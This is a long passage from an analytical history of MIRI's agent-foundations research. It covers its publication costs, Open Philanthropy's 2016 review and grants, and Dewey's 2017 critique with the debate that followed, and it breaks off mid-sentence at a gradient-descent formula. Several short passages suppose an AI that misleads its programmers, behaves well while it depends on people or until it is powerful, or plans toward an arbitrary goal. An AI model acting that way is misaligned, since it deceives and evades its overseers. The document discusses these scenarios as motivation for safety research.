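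A rough calculation supports his point about quantity. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, MIRI budgeted $950,000 for 2014, spent $1.65 million in 2015, and had a budget of $1.75 million at the end of 2016. That makes about $4.35 million for the three years. The list has 34 technical papers for that period, or one for every $128,000. Only 19 of them appeared at a conference or workshop or in a journal or book, at about $229,000 each, and nine were conference papers, at about $483,000 each. These figures overstate the cost per paper, because the money also paid for workshops, visitors, forum research and administration.

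The Future of Life Institute's grantees provide a second comparison. According to the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), they published 43 peer-reviewed papers in 2016. The institute had awarded them about $7 million the year before. If they spent it evenly over three years, they produced about 18 papers per million dollars. Seven papers on MIRI's list appeared at conferences or workshops in 2016, which is four per million. But MIRI was itself a grantee, so some of the 43 papers may be its own, and most of the other grantees worked at universities, which paid many of their salaries and supplied students. The gap is large enough to suggest that MIRI published less for its money, but these figures can't show how much less.

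MIRI's main defence, in Soares's words, was that its problems were often "an awkward fit for academia". He hoped that some deep problems would prove easy once somebody looked outside the standard methods, and described MIRI's best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He also admitted that the notation in the paper on unbounded delays was more unusual than it needed to be, because its authors "aren't natives to this subfield".

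The record partly supports him. Ten conference papers went to six conference series, as one would expect if the problems didn't belong to a single field. Of the six papers that MIRI wrote to support its first agenda, three were never published outside the institute, two appeared at workshops, and one appeared in shortened form at an AGI conference. Conferences prefer results, and these papers mostly pose problems without solving them.

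Decision theory is a bad example for the defence, however, because philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem since 1969 and have journals for the purpose. Schwarz agreed that *Functional Decision Theory* made a significant point, but objected to how Yudkowsky and Soares had written and argued it. *The Journal of Philosophy* then accepted a paper defending the same theory, with a philosopher as first author. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper passed review at ITP after they had, as Soares remembered it, left out the AI motivation entirely. In both cases, acceptance seems to have depended more on whether the paper was written for its field than on whether the problem belonged there.

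MIRI's staff said they had seldom chosen to write for academics. Bensinger told Lewis that of the papers MIRI had sent to Open Philanthropy, only the one on the grain of truth problem was written with publication in mind. Before the review, Soares had put the chance that an outside reviewer would call that paper good above 40%, and the chances for the other four between 8% and 25%.

The choice not to write for academics explains the table for 2014, when seven of twelve papers stayed in-house, better than it explains 2016, when only one of eleven did and outsiders could find nearly all of MIRI's technical work. At the end of 2016, a donor who compared AI safety charities picked the five papers they considered most valuable that year. Four are on MIRI's list, and two of those, on logical induction and on Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, were then only on arXiv. The donor had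 once been an intern at MIRI, but the choice still suggests that counting venues can miss good work.

In 2017 the number of papers fell to five. When the same donor asked MIRI for its main achievements that year, MIRI pointed to posts on its research forum, several about agents that can stably model one another. The donor declined to credit the posts until somebody wrote them up as papers. Counting them might have made 2017 look more productive than 2016, but hardly anyone outside MIRI could judge them.

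## What did Open Philanthropy's 2016 review find?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research more closely than a journal or conference normally would. It was considering a grant of up to $1.5 million a year, but its staff found the work especially hard to evaluate. MIRI was outside academia, and few people clearly had the background to judge its problems. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and set up a review of five of them:

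- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic, HOL (the HOL paper)
- *Optimal Predictors*, Kosoy's unfinished draft on estimating quantities that take too long to calculate
- *Inductive Coherence*, on probabilities for logically related statements
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning from results that arrive late (the online-learning paper)
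- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

All five belonged to highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the first agenda. Open Philanthropy did not review the second agenda thoroughly, because MIRI had done very little work on it by then.

MIRI proposed the results, but Open Philanthropy influenced the choice by asking for work by newer staff, since it wanted to know what one more recruit would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Christiano, who was one of the judges. MIRI also submitted the grain of truth paper, which Soares expected outside reviewers to like best. Open Philanthropy decided not to review it, according to a comment by Bensinger under Soares's *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016). One reason may have been that the paper depends on reflective oracles, which Christiano had helped to invent.

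Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers. Two reviewers read each of the four written works except the HOL paper, which had only one because qualified people were hard to find. This adds up to seven reviews for eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference. The reviewers judged how new and how sound each result was, how hard it would be for others to obtain, and whether it improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computing time.

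Two of the four technical advisers also read each work and judged whether it would help make AI safe. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. At the end of the review, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

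### The HOL paper

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three finished papers, and the warmest was of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. As far as the outside reviewer knew, nobody had previously shown that a general-purpose theorem prover could support programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any depth. The reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and the paper "exceptionally well-written", and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

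The reviewer also warned that the method might fail in practice, since nobody had tried it on a real self-updating program. Fallenstein and Kumar had described a proof system inside HOL but did not seem to have built a checker there that could run, which a self-updating program would need. Soares agreed. He said Kumar was leading a follow-up project, which was going slowly because HOL needed more development. He added that MIRI did not intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers, but wanted to find out whether the theory still worked when programmed and to encourage program verification specialists to make tools for self-modifying systems.

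The advisers were less enthusiastic because they doubted that the problem would arise. One thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but added, "I feel really unexcited about this as safety research." This adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. They also saw easier solutions for a machine that did rely on proof. Designers could add enough assumptions for any finite number of replacements, or let the machine improve separate parts of itself as long as each part kept certain weak properties.

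Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He accepted that a finite chain of assumptions works in a sense, but said that it treats a symptom. MIRI was studying the failure of self-trust as a clue to what was missing from existing theories of reasoning. He also argued that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. This argument assumes that practical systems approximate some formal method. Soares noted that people more or less trust their own reasoning most of the time, and he agreed with the other adviser that a well-founded probabilistic reasoner probably wouldn't have the same problem.

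That adviser was also sceptical, but thought there was room for "legitimate disagreement" and called the paper "a meaningful step forward" if the obstacle was real. They considered it about as promising as other safety research proposals they had seen.

### *Inductive Coherence*

The outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* mainly questioned its motivation. One did not see why anyone should care about its conditions, such as the one on sequences in which each statement implies the next. A person using the method would have to act on its early probabilities, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine how close these were to their final values. Logical inductors, MIRI's best result, later turned out to have a similar limitation.

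The reviewer also complained that the paper does not discuss running time. On day n, the paper's algorithm takes a number of steps doubly exponential in n. If that number were 2 to the power 2ⁿ, day 5 would take about four billion steps and day 10 would take more than 10³⁰⁰. Soares answered that he was starting from ideal methods such as Solomonoff's, which no computer can run, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. His reply fits MIRI's plan of solving problems in principle first, but it does not explain why these particular conditions matter.

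The same reviewer had looked, not very carefully, at two or three other MIRI papers and reacted much the same way. "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities," they wrote, although they were "quite enthusiastic" about the general area. Soares answered that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit established methods.

The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought that others might reasonably disagree. They wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares agreed that this was a weakness and supplied an example. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of induction, one for each property that a formula can express. Each axiom states that if 0 has the property, and every number passes it on to the next, then all numbers have it. Some older methods treat these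 axioms as independent. If each had a probability of 90%, the probability that the first 100 were all true would be

$$0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003,$$

and for infinitely many it would be zero. A reasoner cannot learn anything from the assumption that arithmetic is true if it considers that assumption impossible. *Inductive Coherence* avoids this problem.

One adviser had a different concern, that the paper is more about strength than safety. A system that never notices some pattern could be perfectly safe if it is as uncertain as it should be. An inductively coherent system might be dangerous at any particular moment, because inductive coherence allows it to be certain of something false as long as more computing would correct the mistake. The adviser preferred research like the work on double Q-learning, a modified version of Q-learning that corrects the original's systematic overestimates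 of how good its options are.

Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but he expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help. He thought the real disagreement was about whether a dedicated group could change AI research as much as the move from expert systems to deep learning had, and whether safety required such a change. The adviser thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

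### The online-learning paper

The online-learning paper did worst. It first shows that a learner cannot always match its best forecaster when results may arrive arbitrarily late. For example, if the result of the nth calculation arrives eⁿ steps after the prediction, the learner has seen only six results by step 1,000, which is too few to tell which forecasters are good. One outside reviewer considered this finding new but trivial. The paper's main theorem states that the learner can still approach the best possible forecaster if that forecaster is among those it consults. The reviewer found this assumption very strong and the theorem only "vaguely relevant" to reasoning with limited computing. They also thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question was how to reason without it.

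This reviewer found several faults in the proof. The proof applied a bound meant for a fixed number to one that depended on chance. For example, a fair coin has about a 5% chance of landing heads at least eight times in ten tosses, but if you set the target after the tosses, at the number of heads that came up, the coin always reaches it. The authors had also not ruled out that one part of a test sequence reveals something about later parts, and had asserted without proof that certain quantities form a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired "with considerable effort".

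Soares accepted the criticism and said Taylor had written notes confirming both the Markov property and what the disputed quantities depend on. He did not mention the number that depended on chance. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) last revised *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* on 7 September, the day after MIRI announced the grant.

Soares also replied to the reviewer's question about why the paper did not use the simplest standard method, which averages the forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to those with better records. He pointed to an example in the paper designed to make this method fail, with ever larger batches of claims like those in *Logical Induction*. After a long batch of true claims, the method gives the next claim a probability close to 100%, though the chance that it is true is 50%. Giving less weight to old results does not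 help. This answers the question, but the other outside reviewer doubted that the example justified giving up the usual measure of a learner's performance.

One reviewer thought the paper added "very little to what is already known" and that any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another reviewer, who checked the proof, expected an expert to need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct version. Soares said he agreed with "pretty much all" of the harsher review. He later wrote that the proof had taken less than a week.

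The adviser who reviewed the paper found no substantial technical contribution but thought the general subject worth studying, partly because of a conversation with the other reviewers. If a machine considers a broad enough range of models, one of them may be correct. Its remaining errors then come from too little data or unfinished calculations, and a theory of logical uncertainty would help with the latter. The adviser still preferred to assume that every model is wrong in some way and to build systems that tolerate this.

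Soares, who had counted this paper and *Inductive Coherence* as a single result, replied that neither was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the conflict between the simple methods for the two halves of the problem, because resolving it had led to logical induction. None of the published reviews assesses the two papers as a pair, so Open Philanthropy learned little about the part that MIRI valued most.

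### The forecasts

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares gave probabilities for "bad", "meh" and "good", and warned that he had not thought very hard about them.

| Work | Forecast for outside reviewers (bad / meh / good) | Outside reviewers' verdicts | Advisers' published ratings of its promise for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 25% / 65% / 10% | Very favourable (one reviewer) | "Fairly typical"; "Less promising than usual" |
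| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | One unfavourable, one lukewarm | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
| Online-learning paper | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both unfavourable | "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | "Very mixed", counting the advisers | None |
| Grain of truth paper | Good: above 40% | No review | No review |

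MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and mostly in line with these forecasts. This is accurate for the two papers on logical uncertainty. Soares had predicted that reviewers would accuse the online-learning paper of ignoring obvious simplifications, and they did. He was too pessimistic about the HOL paper. He had expected a few readers to dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had proved impossible, but its reviewer explained why Gödel's theorem did not rule it out. He was also too confident in the proofs, having written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws.

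He had also expected, correctly, that the advisers would be unsure why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. One wrote that *Inductive Coherence* did not explain how it was meant to apply to safety, and another offered to "speculate" about MIRI's reasons. MIRI conceded that its exposition might be weak.

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, an unfavourable review is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good research of this kind gets a cool review 80% of the time and poor research 90% of the time. Someone who starts at 50% and reads one cool review should then put the probability that the research is good at

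$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.9}\approx 47\%.$$

A favourable review would raise the probability that the research is good from 50% to 67%, because good research gets favourable reviews twice as often as bad research. But the reviewers also gave reasons for their verdicts, and a gap in a proof or an unexplained assumption is a flaw in a paper regardless of what MIRI predicted beforehand.

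### How reliable were the judgements?

Open Philanthropy had better evidence about the quality of the papers than about the value of the agenda. Outside experts gave detailed and broadly similar criticisms of both papers on logical uncertainty, and MIRI accepted many of them. The other works had less thorough reviews. The praise for the HOL paper's technical merit rests mainly on one specialist's opinion, since both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge it. The reviews of Kosoy's draft and of logical induction are not public.

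The five results show what MIRI's recent recruits were producing, but they are not a fair sample of its best work. The request for work by newer staff and the omission of the grain of truth paper made MIRI look worse than it deserved, although an organisation that chooses its own papers would normally look better than it deserves.

Judgements of the agenda's value came mostly from the four advisers, who had just published their own research programme, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work on those problems. The advisers could have assessed MIRI honestly while sharing assumptions that counted against it, especially that powerful AI would come from existing machine learning. Open Philanthropy similarly wrote that safety research was probably most effective when closely tied to the latest machine learning, and called this an "intuition".

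Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems* but tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI, so the advisers were not simply favouring their own programme. He had also thought about these questions the longest. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding, but it might also reflect the sympathy of someone who had worked with MIRI.

Dewey's 100 hours should have been the best test of the agenda's value, but Soares later admitted that he had handled their conversations badly. When Dewey wrote down his understanding halfway through, Soares discovered that many ideas he thought he had explained had come across quite differently. Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI's publication record, doubted that poor communication could explain so much, because some of the people involved had previously worked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy had made an unusually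 serious effort to understand the case for the research and had not found it convincing, which counts against MIRI, though less than a clear refutation would have.

### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its first agenda. It also concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy would consider funding. It called this conclusion "particularly tentative" because some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced AI capable of transforming society within 20 years.

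On progress, reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the HOL paper and the mixed verdicts on Kosoy's draft. Summarizing the advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy said the reviewed output was about what it would expect from an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor for one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more in that time.

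This is a harsh comparison, and Lewis, who was no supporter of MIRI, thought it unfair because of how the papers had been selected. It covers a handful of results rather than everything MIRI's staff produced in 18 months, and it measures effort by the finished proofs. Soares argued that the two results on logical uncertainty were easy to prove, and that the impressive step was Garrabrant's recognition that a good reasoner needed both abilities and that the obvious methods for them conflicted. Reviewers would find it much harder to estimate how long someone else would have taken to think of the question than how long the proof would take.

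Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided instead on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. The award dates from August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). It was then the largest grant MIRI had received and made up more than a fifth of that year's contributions.

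Open Philanthropy's main reason for giving anything was that its own assessment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and people clearly qualified to judge its research were hard to find. If the research was better than it looked, support would be especially valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. MIRI could also bring more technical people into the field without drawing many away from the leading laboratories. Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some researchers to focus on how standard approaches might go wrong, and believed MIRI was unusually pessimistic about those approaches. The research might also improve, since most of the staff were new and half the team was turning to machine learning.

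Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that had little to do with the papers. Its advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for describing the alignment problem early and in detail. MIRI had also given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality and to SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted school students, both of which Open Philanthropy was now funding. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review, because GiveWell makes small "participation grants" to charities that take part in its reviews. MIRI had put in several times as much effort as those charities usually do.

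Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced by MIRI's core work after a great deal of study. It believed that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made some mainstream AI researchers dismiss the alignment problem or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour by staff, without describing them. It thought safety research should stay close to machine learning, and was concerned that MIRI's staff, apart from Taylor, had very little practical experience of it. It was also not confident that MIRI would add value with the second agenda, because that work overlapped with standard machine learning, where MIRI might have less of an advantage.

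The staff found it hard to choose an amount and thought they could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 partly as a signal. The amount was similar to what they expected to give good, though not the very best, academic researchers in the field, but they did not think MIRI's research alone was worth that much. They planned to assess MIRI more deeply after two years. To keep their support, MIRI would probably need a clearer case for the first agenda, impressive results from the second, or some other new benefit.

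Open Philanthropy reassessed MIRI after only one very positive review of logical induction, from a machine-learning researcher whom both the field and at least one adviser regarded as outstanding. When it explained its 2017 renewal, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had previously found nobody so well qualified who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

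MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) emphasised that the funder now had a higher opinion of MIRI's technical output. Open Philanthropy's opinion had improved, but its advisers' views, taken together, still left it sceptical of the research's value. It now saw a much more robust case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next review would be no more favourable. He lost, and Shulman asked him to give the money to MIRI.

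## Was this theory likely to help make AI systems safe?

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review left open whether a finished theory of reasoning would make AI systems safer. Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's technical work on AI safety, gave the fullest outside answer in July 2017. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017), he estimated about a 10% chance that a mature theory would help significantly. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and warned that some of it was very likely mistaken. Soares and other researchers replied in the comments.

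### The case as Dewey understood it

For Dewey, highly reliable agent design meant describing the basic parts of reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Ideally, these descriptions would combine into a description of a whole AI system, perhaps an improved AIXI that ignores efficiency. MIRI would also be able to explain why no other description was satisfactory.

Dewey had drafted several detailed arguments for this work, but neither he nor his colleagues found them very persuasive, so he settled on a simple one. It was that advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems are capable enough. Designers who have no satisfactory account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should understand reasoning first. He compared this to basic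 science, in which people such as Maxwell, Einstein and Turing found important truths that would have been hard to predict.

Soares called this a decent summary, but would have said that many mistakes that look small early on make a system extremely hard to align later. He gave an example from the early 1970s, when the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. A program that misses the marker continues past the end of the text, and this was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares did not expect AI code to be free of bugs or proven safe. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it couldn't build general AI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but didn't know how to fix it.

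Dewey had thought the case rested on dangers that nobody could foresee. Soares said MIRI mostly had foreseeable ones in mind, such as a system that misleads its programmers because their false beliefs help it reach its goal. But MIRI did not match each research problem to a particular failure. For example, it studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world has to deal with it, and people who understand how a system reasons can address many kinds of failure. This reasoning is coherent, but it makes MIRI's choice of problems hard to test, since no particular failure would show that the choice was wrong.

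### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Dewey mainly doubted that people would be able to understand early advanced AI in the theory's terms. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor are closely related to MIRI's work, and as far as he could tell nobody had applied them to real systems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

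An approximation simple enough to run might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Someone might also correctly describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, yet still not understand how the network works or how it might fail. Much of Dewey's remaining confidence came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. Advanced AI has so far resembled it, which makes his doubts seem more justified now than they did then.

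Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalizing complexity and searching through possible actions. He considered Bayes' rule a better precedent. Machine-learning researchers use it to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

Kaj Sotala suggested a more modest role for the theory, like the one temporal logic plays in programming. Software that runs several processes at once often fails because two of them change the same data in the wrong order or wait for each other forever. Programmers use temporal logic to state exactly what they want, for example that a process that needs a resource will eventually get it. This makes one difficult part of the program easier to design and check without describing the whole program. Sotala's suggestion is a more plausible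 route from MIRI's theory to practice because it does not need the complete description that Dewey thought unworkable.

Dewey also said that an attempt to apply the theory to existing AI would be most likely to change his mind. AlphaGo, for example, cannot search the whole game tree, so it has to estimate the results of calculations it has not done. He suggested that research on logical uncertainty might help people understand how such systems could fail.

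### Few supporters among AI researchers

Dewey would have expected more AI researchers to support the work if it were very promising. He accepted that MIRI's unusual way of writing put some of them off, but did not think this was enough to explain why more did not support it. The reviewers in 2016 had generally described the papers accurately. He relied most on the four technical advisers, whom he considered among the best-qualified outsiders.

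Academics did take up other parts of MIRI's agenda. Stuart Russell had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work, and researchers at his Berkeley centre were publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify values. Dewey thought this made it harder to blame poor communication for the lack of interest in the rest. He did blame poor communication for the cool reception of MIRI's decision theory, but there he could rely on philosophers who had examined the work.

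Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, questioned the choice of advisers. All four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also funded OpenAI, apparently without consulting advisers who were likely to be critical of it. Steinhardt replied that he was "pretty critical of deep learning" and could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano. But he agreed that Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on the organisation. Dai then named eight other people who knew MIRI's research well. Three of them had since joined MIRI's staff, which shows how hard it was to find well-informed, independent judges.

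### Learning to reason from people

Dewey thought researchers had a better option, based largely on Christiano's ideas. They could train AI systems to reason as people do, either by matching human demonstrations or by seeking human approval for their reasoning. A system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. The systems could also learn to check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or an action could do serious harm.

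Dewey did not think this would be vastly harder than what machine learning could already do, because the systems would not need to copy human judgement perfectly. Christiano had argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. If its idea of their wishes was roughly right, it would ask them what to do, and their answers would correct it. Dewey also expected that, if MIRI was right about the gaps in people's understanding, some of the resulting failures would appear in earlier systems, while there was time to respond. He acknowledged that a system that behaves well only until it is powerful would not give this warning.

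Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had looked for its faults. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. He also pointed out that if a human overseer rejects a dangerous technique, the AI still has to compete with rivals that use it. Steinhardt replied that Christiano had also written far less to justify his approach, and said he understood it better than MIRI's even though he had spent more time on MIRI's.

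Christiano answered that his proposal was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that he was already writing code for it. He argued that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems, since logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. If so, researchers had good reason to work on the shared problems before decision theory or self-reference.

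He even thought that solving MIRI's problems would solve one of his own, which was how to combine many short pieces of human reasoning into something more capable than one person. Dai disagreed, because a finished theory might tell an agent to search for the plan with the highest utility, and a person without a utility function could not follow that instruction.

Dewey gave rough estimates, some with question marks. He thought the theory had about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. Also accounting for its lack of supporters, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% if they did a reasonable amount.

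He was about 75% confident that other research, particularly learning from people, was more promising. If he had assumed that MIRI's theory would be useless whenever this was true, his estimate would have been 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, so his 10% seems to allow for some benefit even then. Both of his main figures also assume that somebody completes the theory. If the chance of that were, say, one in five, the chance of a significant benefit would be 2%.

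### Reasoning that designers do not understand

After conversations with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, Jessica Taylor had tried to state MIRI's argument more precisely. She distinguished *top-level reasoning*, which a system does in a way its designers understand, from *subsystem reasoning*, which the top level produces and the designers do not understand in detail. In AlphaGo, the search through moves and the training by self-play are top-level reasoning, and the neural network's process for suggesting a move is subsystem reasoning.

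According to the argument, the first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at planning. If AI develops in the usual way, this planning will arise inside a subsystem rather than at the top level. It will then have a more or less arbitrary goal, which could lead to catastrophe. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning that people could build AI around, so that they could understand the planning. They would still have to give the system the right goal.

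Soares added that he did not think designers needed to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable system. He saw this as the danger, and would have been less worried if building one required that understanding.

Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the first step. He thought the first systems with such power might plan well only within certain domains, just as AlphaGo plans well in Go without any concept of the physical world. Taylor herself acknowledged that, even if people need to understand good reasoning, nobody had clearly shown that they should study it through problems such as decision theory. She thought this choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

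### Four cases for the work

The two sides also had different arguments in mind, which Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted into four cases in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

| Case | Claim | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research has some value for safety | It may advance AI capabilities faster than safety |
| Deconfusion | People must become less confused about agents before they can align AI, even if no exact theory results | Other research also reduces confusion, and an inexact theory may not help |
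| Precise specification | An exact theory will let people build an AI system that they understand from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may be too costly to apply |
| Prediction | An exact theory will show roughly how any AI system will behave | The same as for precise specification |

The last two cases differ in how much they demand. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict the advanced AI system x. Precise specification requires a theory that makes the first of these statements true, and prediction requires one that makes the second true:

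$$\exists x\,P(x)\qquad\qquad\forall x\,P(x)$$

Precise specification requires only one system that people understand, but for prediction the theory must cover every system, including neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands.

Rice and Manheim found that MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Abram Demski expected that people would one day build agents from the ground up, but did not necessarily claim to be working towards this. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, though John Wentworth, another safety researcher, did. Dewey had objected to complete axiomatic descriptions, which matter mainly for building agents from the ground up and for prediction, so some of his criticism did not address Soares's argument.

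Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, also objected to deconfusion, because he thought MIRI's theories would always be relatively imprecise. An imprecise theory can help with what it directly describes, but he doubted that it could support conclusions several steps away, such as those that go from ideal reasoning to machine learning and then to general AI. Dai, who had argued for the incidental value of decision theory, gave up his own research on it partly because it might speed up AI capabilities.

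Rice and Manheim also wrote out what someone must believe to make this research a top priority:

$$M\wedge\neg L\wedge\big(D\vee(F\wedge H)\vee R\big)$$

M is the claim that AI safety matters, and L that safety research on machine learning is promising. D is the claim that even an imprecise theory helps to align AI. F is the claim that people can find a precise theory, and H that this theory would help. R is the claim that people can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. Anyone who accepts L must reject the conclusion, whatever they think of the theory, and Dewey makes an argument of this kind when he favors learning from people. The formula should also require that a theory satisfying R would help, an objection that Rice and Manheim mention themselves.

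### Facts, and how hard alignment is

The development of AI can help settle some of these disagreements, such as whether advanced AI grows out of machine learning and whether a theory of ideal reasoning can usefully describe a neural network. MIRI and its critics differed little on the first question. Soares accepted in 2016 that people would probably build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of them. Dewey was not sure how much he and MIRI disagreed about whether the theory would apply, and he thought they might disagree more about how well other research would work.

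Whether this theory was likely to help depends on how hard alignment is. If people can notice and correct mistakes in time, they can learn from experiments, and theory is one useful contribution among several. If a single mistake could be final, they need to understand much more in advance. One commenter, Tobias, said that a sudden leap in AI would favour MIRI's approach, because people might have only one attempt, while gradual progress would let them test several methods. Another commenter replied that a misaligned AI might behave well for as long as it depended on people, however slowly AI advanced. A further reply was that an AI facing many competitors might doubt that it would ever win, and so act early and reveal itself.

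Researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

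### Why Open Philanthropy gave more

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from bringing more people into the field, and MIRI's theory was less useful for that than other safety research. But other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect the theory, so support could make a difference, and MIRI could put more money to use. He wanted enough of the work to continue that people could find out if it was more important than it seemed. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for this, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

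In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had expected to. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the rate of the 2016 grant.

The main new evidence was the favourable review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy would not normally have made such a grant because of one review, but it already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness and distinctive perspective. It still had doubts about the approach, since an excellent theorem about reasoning may have no use in a real AI system.

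According to MIRI, the grant covered half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend each year from 2018 to 2020, on condition that MIRI raised the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoids providing more than half of an organisation's funding, so that the organisation does not depend on it too much. The two halves came to $2.5 million a year, over 40% more than MIRI's budget at the end of 2016. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping to pay for growth, about which Dewey had been ambivalent, although some of the money was for engineers rather than theorists.

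In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years. Its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little.

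## Why did MIRI leave this programme after 2017, and what became of it?

When Open Philanthropy made its larger grant in October 2017, MIRI was already moving its main effort to new research that it planned to keep private. Work on the first agenda continued, but the second had faded by then. *2018 Update*, which Soares (2018) wrote with several colleagues, explained the new directions at length but left out the technical details.

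The most ambitious of them was a search for another way to produce capable AI systems. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*. If w stands for the network's adjustable numbers and L(w) for its error on the training examples, each step makes the change

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

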